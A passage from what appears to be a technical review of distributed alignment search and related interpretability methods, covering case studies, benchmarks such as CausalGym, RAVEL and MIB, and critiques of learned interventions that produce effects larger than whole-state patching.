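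Sasaki and colleagues also compared alternative sets of variables, using the task of deciding which of two quantities is larger. One high-level model stores the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers on a base-10 logarithmic scale is 1.96, and the difference between the units is −2. The sum is −0.04, so 110 cm is slightly shorter than 1.2 m. Another model stores the size of each quantity after conversion to a common unit.

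The researchers gave each high-level model a total of 1,024 dimensions and took each variable from a different source input. The output was predicted to change in half of the pairs, so chance was 0.50. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the two differences had the highest IIA at every layer reported, though the other high-level models also scored above chance. The other language models, including two instruction-tuned ones, showed the same pattern.

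This result supports a claim about which values Qwen stores, but not the claim that Qwen compares them roughly. The high-level model in the DAS experiment adds the two differences exactly, so it always gives the correct answer. The evidence for rough comparison comes from the statistical models of Qwen's preferences described earlier.

### Three explanations for a pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used Boundless DAS to test three high-level models of pronoun choice in six instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters: group binding, recency and stereotype. For example, a text might use "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, followed by a sentence with a missing pronoun for the technician. Group binding gives the correct pronoun, "they". Recency gives "she", the most recent pronoun, and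 stereotype might give "he", based on a stereotype about technicians.

Three datasets of 14,400 examples each test group binding, recency and stereotype as explanations of a model's pronoun choice. In each dataset, two of the explanations predict the same pronoun for the source input and the third predicts a different one, which should isolate the third explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) often did not separate them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the dataset meant to isolate group binding, IIA was 0.93 for group binding, 0.95 for recency and 1.00 for stereotype.

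Trinley and colleagues ran a stricter test by freezing the learned rotations and applying each one to all three datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the dataset meant to isolate recency and at most 0.12 on the other two, as expected if its subspace stores only the most recent pronoun. But in OLMo-2-1B, the recency rotation also scored 0.83 on the group-binding dataset, where the group-binding rotation scored 0.36. They conclude that recency has its own subspace, while group binding and stereotype overlap. The evidence for three separate variables is therefore weak, even though DAS found a subspace for each.

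They also report that a weighted mixture of the three explanations accounts for 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour. These percentages measure how similar two probability distributions over "he", "she" and "they" are, rather than IIA. The measure is lenient, since a mixture reduced to stereotype alone still scored 87–99% in the same ten models. The researchers collected these distributions by copying whole hidden states, so the results do not test the subspaces that DAS learned.

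An experiment on attention heads provides stronger evidence that the mechanisms compete. The researchers found one head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that copied the most recent pronoun. Setting its output to zero raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 new examples, while removing a random head lowered accuracy by 5 points.

### A shortcut with medical risks

Among these studies, the clearest application to a safety problem concerns drug names. Many drug names have standard endings that indicate a class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented names such as "dimicillin" and found that models often described them as real drugs with the properties of the class indicated by the ending. When a model has learned little about a real drug, it may likewise attribute to it the properties of another drug with the same ending.

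To find where the ending has its effect, the researchers ran OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on names with an invented beginning and ending, such as "dimiglimto", and replaced single hidden states with those from a run on "dimicillin". In both models, this had strong effects at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Copying from names with a real beginning and an invented ending had much weaker effects. Using DAS, they also found directions in the early and middle layers that could push the models' answers either way.

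Interventions were useful here because the models' own explanations rarely mentioned the ending. Mo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 70 names with an invented beginning and a real ending, and asked it to choose a definition for each and explain its choice. The model chose the definition that matched the ending for 41 names, but only eight of those 41 explanations mentioned the ending.

The belief-tracking study may also be relevant to safety, since a model that deceives someone may need to represent what that person believes. Prakash and colleagues cite detecting deception and persuasion as a reason for this kind of research. But their stories only test whether a model can answer questions about other people's beliefs.

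### The range of tasks and models

Nearly all the successful tests involve short answers, such as a drink, a month or a pronoun. The high-level models have few variables, and the researchers could write down at least one correct algorithm before they began. Most of the prompts come from templates, so changing one word produces a suitable source input. Because BigToM's stories are more natural, Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all their experiments on them.

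The carry study is the main exception. Its model wrote out the calculation over many tokens, and the search mostly failed. Sasaki and colleagues expect similar difficulties with models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may spread the relevant information over many generated tokens, so an experimenter cannot assume that a variable is at the same position for every input.

The methods also become less precise as models grow. Trinley and colleagues considered it infeasible to search all layers with DAS in models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, so they copied whole hidden states instead. Prakash and colleagues did the same in the 405-billion-parameter Llama because they lacked computing power. That model is nearly 60 times the size of Alpaca, but the tests on it show only which tokens and layers matter, not which subspaces.

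Many widely deployed models are closed, so outside researchers can observe their outputs but cannot swap their hidden states. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) could therefore study closed models only through their answers. They asked models questions such as what is not the capital of Spain, and counted how often a model repeated the answer it had correctly given to the question without "not". GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and the open model Gemma 3-12B-IT in 53%.

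The researchers could look for the cause of the error only in open models, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters. In Gemma, they found a direction in the hidden state at the last token that carries the effect of the negation. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The closed models make the same kind of error at similar rates, but the mechanism could be different.

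## How the method compares with other ways of locating variables

The studies described so far used different tasks, prompts and search settings, so their scores do not show whether DAS locates variables better than other methods. A benchmark allows this comparison by using the same tasks, models and input pairs for every method. Ideally, it would compare each result with the variable's true location, but nobody knows that location in an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known mechanism so that they could score results against it, but they did this for a separate test of which components matter to a task. Their tests for locating variables include no such model.

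A benchmark can instead measure what happens when a subspace's contents are replaced with those from another input. If the subspace stores a city's country, the swap should change the model's answers about the country but not about the city's other attributes. Whole-state patching may change the country answers as expected, but it tends to change the others too because it copies everything.

### Verbs and cities

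Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven methods on 29 tasks about English, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method had to supply one direction in the hidden state, and the researchers swapped the state's position along that direction. They scored the swap by

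ln[ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ],

where p is a probability before the swap and p′ a probability after it. If the model favours "is" by 9 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 9 to 1 after it, the score is ln 81, or 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0.

DAS had by far the largest effects. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, its effect averaged 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the directions that probes use and 0.01 for random directions. However, only DAS used the model's outputs during training. To find out how much this mattered, Arora and colleagues replaced the answer words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and retrained every method. They then subtracted each method's effect on the arbitrary words from its effect on the real ones. By this measure, probes scored 3.79 and DAS 2.48. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that DAS typically had two to three times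 the effect of copying the whole hidden state.

Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL to test whether a swap leaves other variables unchanged, which CausalGym does not test. RAVEL covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, with several attributes for each kind. For example, the base prompt might ask which country Paris is in, and the source input might be "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the country from the source should change the answer from "France" to "Japan". The same swap in a prompt that asks what language people in Paris speak should leave the answer as "French".

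The cause score is the share of successful changes, and the isolation score is the share of answers that correctly stay the same. RAVEL averages the two. Because the researchers mostly used prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap with no effect would have a cause score near 0% and an isolation score near 100%, for an average of about 50%.

On Llama2-7B, whole-state patching scored 40.5% on cities and other entities absent from the training data. A mask over neurons scored 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. DAS scored 60.1% when its training also included pairs for which the answer should stay the same. On new prompt templates, this version scored 65.6% and ordinary DAS 57.3%.

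Even with this extra training, DAS could not separate a city's country from its language, though it could separate language from continent. All five methods that learned from labels had difficulty separating the same pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that such failures reveal how the model organises its knowledge. However, all the methods intervened only on the last token of the name, so the attributes might be separable elsewhere.

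### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which they published in 2025. It has five tasks for locating variables:

- completing a sentence with the right one of two names;
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object;
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
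- answering multiple-choice science questions at school level;
- giving a city's country, continent or language.

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. None of them is instruction-tuned. Mueller and colleagues focused on tasks that a given model performed with at least 75% accuracy, since a model that cannot do a task is unlikely to contain the variables for it.

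In the multiple-choice task, MIB's fixed counterparts, which serve as source inputs, can separate two variables. One base prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour, and the options gray (A), black (B), white (C) and brown (D), so the answer is D. Its counterpart might list the correct colour second and label the options K, P, T and X, so that the answer is P. The high-level model has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter. Copying the position from the counterpart should make the model output B, the letter of the second option in the base prompt, while copying the letter should make it output P.

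Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with three kinds of mask and with whole-state patching. The masks select from neurons, principal components or the features that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild hidden states. The table shows IIA on Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers and sets of counterparts, with the figure for the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the correct option | Letter of the correct option | Carry in addition | City's country |
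|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole-state patching | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS has the highest average for every variable in the table. The best layer's score is usually more relevant to whether a model stores a variable, because the model may store it in only some layers. The average is higher when a method succeeds at many layers, including any layers where a flexible search produces the right output even though the variable isn't there.

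A perfect IIA does not always mean that a method has isolated a variable, as the scores of 100 for the letter show. The network computes its output from the hidden state at the top layer and last token alone. Copying that whole state therefore gives the source input's answer, which is what the high-level model predicts for a swap of the letter. Whole-state patching passes this test even though it also copies everything else in the hidden state.

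The position is a harder test because the output should combine the source's position with the base prompt's letters. If the copied state already contains the source's letter, P, the model will output P instead of the base prompt's letter, B. Whole-state patching can therefore succeed only at a layer where the model has stored the position but has not yet looked up the letter. On Llama-3.1 8B, whole-state patching scored 68 at its best layer, while DAS, which copies only a subspace, scored 91.

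On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, whole-state patching reached 99 for the position and DAS reached 100. Some layer apparently holds the position before the letter is there, much as the hidden state in the belief-tracking study held a pointer to a drink before the drink itself. An experimenter who only wants to know whether Qwen uses the position therefore doesn't need to train a subspace. DAS did much better in the average over layers, scoring 78 to whole-state patching's 49.

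### The carry and other low scores

None of the methods located the carry variable well. On Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 31 (35), about the same as whole-state patching at 29 (35) and below the neuron mask at 33 (43). On Llama-3.1 8B, DAS scored only 65 at its best layer. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that this model solves over 99% of such addition problems, but that no rotation aligns its carry variable.

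As in the carry study on Olmo 3, the methods may have missed the carry variable, or the model may add without computing a separate carry. A ranking of methods is easier to interpret for the position of the correct option, because the high scores there make it more plausible that the variable exists.

Moderate scores are also ambiguous when they mix pairs for which the variable changes with pairs for which it stays the same. If a test set has equal numbers of each, a method can score 64% by succeeding on 64% of both kinds, or by succeeding on 28% of the pairs where the variable changes and all of the pairs where it doesn't. A method that finds nothing scores 50%. *PLOT* (2026) criticises MIB and earlier studies by Wu, Geiger and their colleagues for this mixing, and evaluates the two kinds of pair separately.

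### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find features that each represent a single concept. Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders do not require a high-level model, so their features might suggest variables that nobody has proposed.

In Huang and colleagues' RAVEL experiments, the autoencoder had 16,384 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The researchers used a classifier to choose the features for each attribute, much as one would train a probe. Swapping those features scored 48.6% on new entities, slightly below what a swap with no effect would score.

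MIB tests sparse autoencoders more fairly. It trains the mask that selects their features on the same labeled swaps as the mask over neurons, so the two methods differ mainly in the features they can choose from. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's features are generally no better than neurons. They name one exception, the variable for a city's continent in Gemma-2 2B, where the autoencoder scored 72 at its best layer, compared with 71 for neurons, but averaged 64, compared with 66.

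They also describe autoencoders as highly variable. On Llama-3.1 8B, the mask over autoencoder features scored 99 for the letter of the correct option but only 65 for its position, below the 68 for whole-state patching. If the autoencoder rebuilt hidden states perfectly, a mask that selected every feature would be the same as whole-state patching, so reconstruction errors may explain part of the shortfall. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger these errors are, the less faithful the method is to the model. A rotation avoids this problem because its inverse recovers the hidden state almost exactly.

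Researchers still use RAVEL to evaluate new autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for them, trains a mask to transfer features from one city to another, then averages a cause score and an isolation score. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B scored 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation. Its average of 0.72 is well above the 0.50 that a swap with no effect would score, but it can't be compared directly with the earlier score on Llama2-7B because the model, the autoencoder and the way of selecting features all differ.

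### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the track on finding important components, but only one, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the track on locating variables. Entrants to this track uploaded a function that re-expresses the hidden state, that function's inverse, and a list of the coordinates that should hold the variable.

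The team submitted two extensions of DAS. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the non-linear version passes the features through a small extra network during training, which lets it learn dependencies that no single direction captures. The orthogonal version leaves out this network and applies only tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The table compares both with DAS on Llama-3.1 8B. A dash means the team submitted no result.

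| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal version | Non-linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the correct option | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the correct option | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains were large for cities, up to 15 points for the country at the best layer. The orthogonal and non-linear versions scored almost the same there, so the extra network in the non-linear version seems to have added little. For the carry, the orthogonal version did not improve on DAS. For the position of the correct option on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the non-linear version scored 81 (100), while DAS and the orthogonal version both scored 78 (100).

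Small differences on the multiple-choice task may be noise. The task has only 110 training prompts and 50 prompts in each test set, so a single prompt accounts for two percentage points of the score on any one test set.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that highly flexible maps can succeed almost anywhere, so the organisers ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods locate variables the models actually use. They kept the leaderboard open for later submissions.

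*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) shows that training data and budget can affect such comparisons too. Its method also learns a rotation with a fixed number of dimensions, but without a runnable high-level model or a prepared list of pairs with known answers. In the main comparison with MIB's published scores, the method matched or exceeded DAS at the best layer in all but two cases. For the carry on Gemma-2 2B, it averaged 38 over layers, compared with 31 for DAS. On RAVEL, however, it scored lower than DAS for every model and variable tested.

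The published DAS scores in MIB came from training with fewer updates and only the prepared pairs. With the same amount of data and training, the two methods performed equally well. Some of the new method's apparent lead therefore came from its extra data and training, and DAS can probably score higher than its published MIB results.

### Training and scoring on the same quantity

DAS has an advantage in all these comparisons because it trains on almost the same quantity the benchmarks measure, whereas fitting probes and principal components doesn't use the model's output.

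MIB does train its masks on swaps, so their comparison with DAS is more even. But a mask over a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 adjustable weights, while DAS with a 128-dimensional subspace has 524,288. The extra weights help DAS find a variable that spans many neurons, but they also allow more ways to produce the predicted output without finding the variable.

Tests on new data correct for part of this advantage, because a rotation that had only memorised its training pairs would fail on them. RAVEL holds out a quarter of the entities for one test and a quarter of the prompt templates for another. MIB keeps some of its test prompts private, and its private sentences for the name task use names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. These precautions make it unlikely that the high scores come from memorisation, or from researchers adjusting a method until it suits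 the test set.

However, held-out prompts, like the transfer tests on Alpaca, cannot rule out a direction that steers the output but plays no part in how the model normally solves the task. CausalGym's control task shows that this is a practical concern. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores imply that DAS had an average effect of at least 7.5 on arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give", more than twice the effect that probes had on the real answers. These words had no natural connection to the grammar in the task, but the learned directions still controlled them on sentences outside the training set.

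## Whether the network produces the effect itself

The usual argument is that if swapping a learned subspace changes the output as the high-level model predicts, the network uses that subspace to compute its answer. This assumes that the swap triggers only processes that the network also runs on ordinary inputs. CausalGym's results for arbitrary answer words give a reason to doubt that assumption.

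### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the assumption can fail in a very small network. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The output always equals the input, which reaches it through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ also holds the input, but it is disconnected, meaning that no change to it can affect the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 for every input, but the output would change if its value did.

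Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful swap should make the network output 5. The second-to-last swap in the table uses the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along that direction is 4/√2, so the swap changes the base state by (2, 2, 0).

| What the experimenter copies | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
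| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixed direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, although copying h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which changes the output. An objective that rewards only the predicted output does not distinguish this direction from h₃.

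### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For example, "Mary and John met for lunch, and John passed the salt to" should end in "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

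The researchers used DAS to learn one direction for this signal among the MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the 768-number hidden state after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. This should make the model predict the wrong name. The logit difference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A 100% reduction makes the names equally likely, and a negative reduction means the gap in favor of the right name grew.

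| What the researchers copied | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
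| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP converts its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected and have no effect on its output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, just as the mixed direction's effect in the small network depended on h₁. Copying all of the MLP's activations from the source input did not move the answer toward the other name at all.

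The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. An MLP can therefore contain such a direction without having learned anything about names. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate with each other.

Alternatively, the MLP might really contain two subspaces that carry the signal, with effects that cancel when both change together. Makelov and colleagues accept that their swaps cannot rule this out, but they find it implausible that so many blocks would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

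They consider the direction in the hidden state faithful to the model's computation because the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it and it closely resembles the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the later heads. They recommend running DAS on hidden states, as the Alpaca study did, and checking which components read from and write to a learned direction as well as its effect on the output.

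They report a similar case for facts. In GPT2-XL, one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or copied the whole MLP. This may also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first use the three-unit network to argue against the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. The output also stays the same if h₂ falls by 1 while h₃ rises by 2, so even the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore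 reject the direction of h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as correct.

The figure is 1.8 because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as DAS requires, the swap outputs 5. But the mixed direction leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it also outputs 5. Neither version of the test can separate the right direction from the wrong one in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vectors, so shortening does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

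The reply also offers a second description of the small network. Let a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Then

y = √2·a − √2·b + h₃ = x − x + x.

Described this way, the network makes three copies of the input, and two of them cancel. The mixed direction is a, which does carry a copy, and swapping it gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. These axes are mathematically as valid as the original ones. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice is artificial in their small example. But in a language model, an equivalent description would have to mix the MLP's neurons with numbers from other components, which seem to do different jobs.

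Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from language models is weak. They would call the search a failure because the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, whereas GPT-2 solves over 90% of the sentences. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing any answers. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently removes half the logit difference matters.

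The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. The researchers found each direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS therefore only had to find a direction that produces one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The two sides largely agree on the measurements. In the reply's own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state after layer 8. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR. The two sides disagree about what an effect means when it appears only under a swap. In the reply, a well-supported example would count as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do under intervention, but the result for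 the whole MLP counts strongly against the learned direction as an explanation of how GPT-2 chooses a name on ordinary sentences.

### States that no input produces

Checking whether the swapped state resembles ordinary ones does not settle such cases, because swapping the correct unit can also produce an unusual state. In the three-unit network, every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x). Neither the state produced by the mixed direction, (3, 2, 1), nor the one produced by copying h₃, the correct unit, (1, 0, 5), has that form.

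*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps of this kind will produce some states outside the ordinary range, unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. The researchers also measured such departures in trained models, under Boundless DAS and two other common kinds of intervention.

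They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, the state (1, 0, 5) differs from the source state (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the swap. The unit h₂ is such a pathway.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and this difference also leaves the output unchanged, since 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The departure is therefore harmless to a claim about the output alone, but it undermines a claim about which units carry the input.

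A hidden pathway can also change behaviour in situations that the experimenter did not test. In one constructed network, an intervention changes the output from class B to class A by activating a unit that is inactive on all ordinary examples. A third class, C, normally wins only when a separate context value exceeds 1, but after the intervention it wins as soon as that value exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see the predicted answer every time.

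Grant and colleagues tried an extra training term with Boundless DAS that pulls each swapped state toward the average of ordinary states with the same high-level variable values. In small artificial tasks, rotations trained with a version of this term worked better on classes outside the training set. However, the researchers have no general method for telling which departures from ordinary states are harmful. A smaller departure lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not rule one out.

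### How a part can have more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) compares the size of a learned effect with that of whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it adds nothing of its own.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient, which gives how quickly the output score changes along each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we treat the score as changing along a straight line, copying the whole state changes the score by w · Δ. If we split the state into perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on, then

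w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

Each term on the right is the effect of swapping one direction alone, so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part exceeds the effect of the whole exactly when the combined effect of the other parts is negative. For example, if one part contributes +3 and the rest contribute −2, copying the whole state has an effect of +1, while copying the first part alone has an effect of +3.

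This can happen without two opposing mechanisms. Suppose the input changes only the first of two coordinates, so that Δ = (1, 0), and the score depends equally on both, so that w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The first swap moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which the input never changed, and the perpendicular swap would move it back. If the score depends only on the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), copying the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

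The training objective determines whether a search will choose such a direction. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the network's own response to the source input. This objective therefore favours directions whose effects are larger than that of swapping the whole state.

At the top layer and last position, when a task has only two possible answers, one angle predicts how far this can go. Let θ be the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that determines the output score. The largest effect of any single direction, as a multiple of the effect of the whole state, is approximately

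½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The formula gives 1.21 at 45 degrees, the angle in the example above. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees in language models, and at that angle the formula gives 3.3.

### Changing only the training objective

They tested this on fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and on 90 tasks, including those of CausalGym and some based on RAVEL. For each task, they measured the change in the log odds of the source answer over the base answer when the network runs on the source input instead of the base input. This change is the total effect, and patching the whole state at the top layer and last position reproduces it exactly.

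They then trained a single DAS direction at this location with different objectives, starting from the same random directions each time. The table gives the range of the fourteen models' median effects, except in the last row.

| Training objective | What it rewards | Effect as a multiple of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The highest possible probability for the source answer | 1.64–3.00 |
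| CDAS | The same probabilities for all next tokens as on the source input | 0.91–1.06 |
| Squared error | The total effect on each pair | Typically within 3% of 1 |

With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The other objectives used the same network, data and starting directions, so most of the excess comes from the objective. The problem did not shrink with scale. Among three sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, the effect of cross-entropy DAS was typically 16–29% larger in the biggest model than in the smallest.

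A second feature of the inputs could have caused the excess by pushing the output in the opposite direction. For example, CausalGym's tasks on singular and plural subjects change the noun itself along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the input pairs in these tasks so that only the number changed, and the effect of cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

Overfitting to particular prompts also cannot explain all of the excess. In the task with two names, the excess remained on new sentence templates in all 13 cases, but it often disappeared in other tests with new templates or grammatical constructions.

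CDAS comes from research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its hidden states. In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that steering methods overfit because they borrow strong objectives from fine-tuning, and that this sometimes makes the text they produce unnatural. CDAS keeps the swap that DAS uses but trains it to match a whole distribution of next-token probabilities. If the model gives the source answer a probability of 0.7, cross-entropy still trains the swap toward a probability of 1, while matching trains it toward 0.7. On a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always outperform methods trained on preferences, so the weaker objective can reduce control over the output.

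Its typical effect at the top layer is close to the total effect, but individual results in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times the total effect. Matching all the next-token probabilities does not guarantee the right change between two particular answers.

### Excess effects in earlier layers

In earlier layers, one position usually carries only part of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Patching the whole state there can produce much less than the total effect, so each combination of layer and position needs its own reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared whole-state patching with cross-entropy DAS at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in six models with up to about 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them.

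At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also copied the most helpful other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but a map of them would mark such places as relevant to the task.

Much of the excess depends on attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more to the changed position, even where copying the whole state would leave that attention unchanged. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, 58% of the summed excess disappeared. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect under the same restriction, so the restriction does not disable interventions in general.

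Training toward the total effect does not solve the problem in these layers. CDAS still produced effects at 3,720 places where whole-state patching had none, because it is trained to reproduce the network's final response to the source input whether or not the chosen place contributes to that response. When the researchers instead minimized the squared error between the learned effect and the effect of whole-state patching at each place, the two stayed close.

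### The CausalGym ranking and accuracy scores

In CausalGym's published scores, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 112 of 1,740. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead in the benchmark to this excess over whole-state patching. When they rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models, the excess at the places where DAS scored best accounted for the entire gap between the two methods' scores.

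They also found that the benchmark's code passes the token positions of the base and source inputs in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the order raised the scores of probes, and of directions based on the difference between class averages, to nearly the level of whole-state patching. DAS still ranked first on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran, so the error does not explain its lead.

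CausalGym's control for arbitrary answer words supports the same conclusion. When CausalGym subtracted the effect on those words, DAS scored no higher than whole-state patching on the median task in any model with 70 million parameters or more. The ranking shows that DAS is the best of these methods at changing the output, but it is not evidence that DAS locates variables more precisely.

Accuracy can hide an excess because it counts a swap that barely produces the right answer the same as one that gives that answer a probability near 1. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess at the top layer, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right. In 555 cases, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching, and so more accurate than the network itself on the source inputs. Similarly, the learned subspace in Alpaca may have pushed some answers further than the model's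 own comparison does, which could also help explain why the left boundary algorithm reached an IIA of 0.90 when the model's task accuracy was only 0.85.

### A reference to report with each learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

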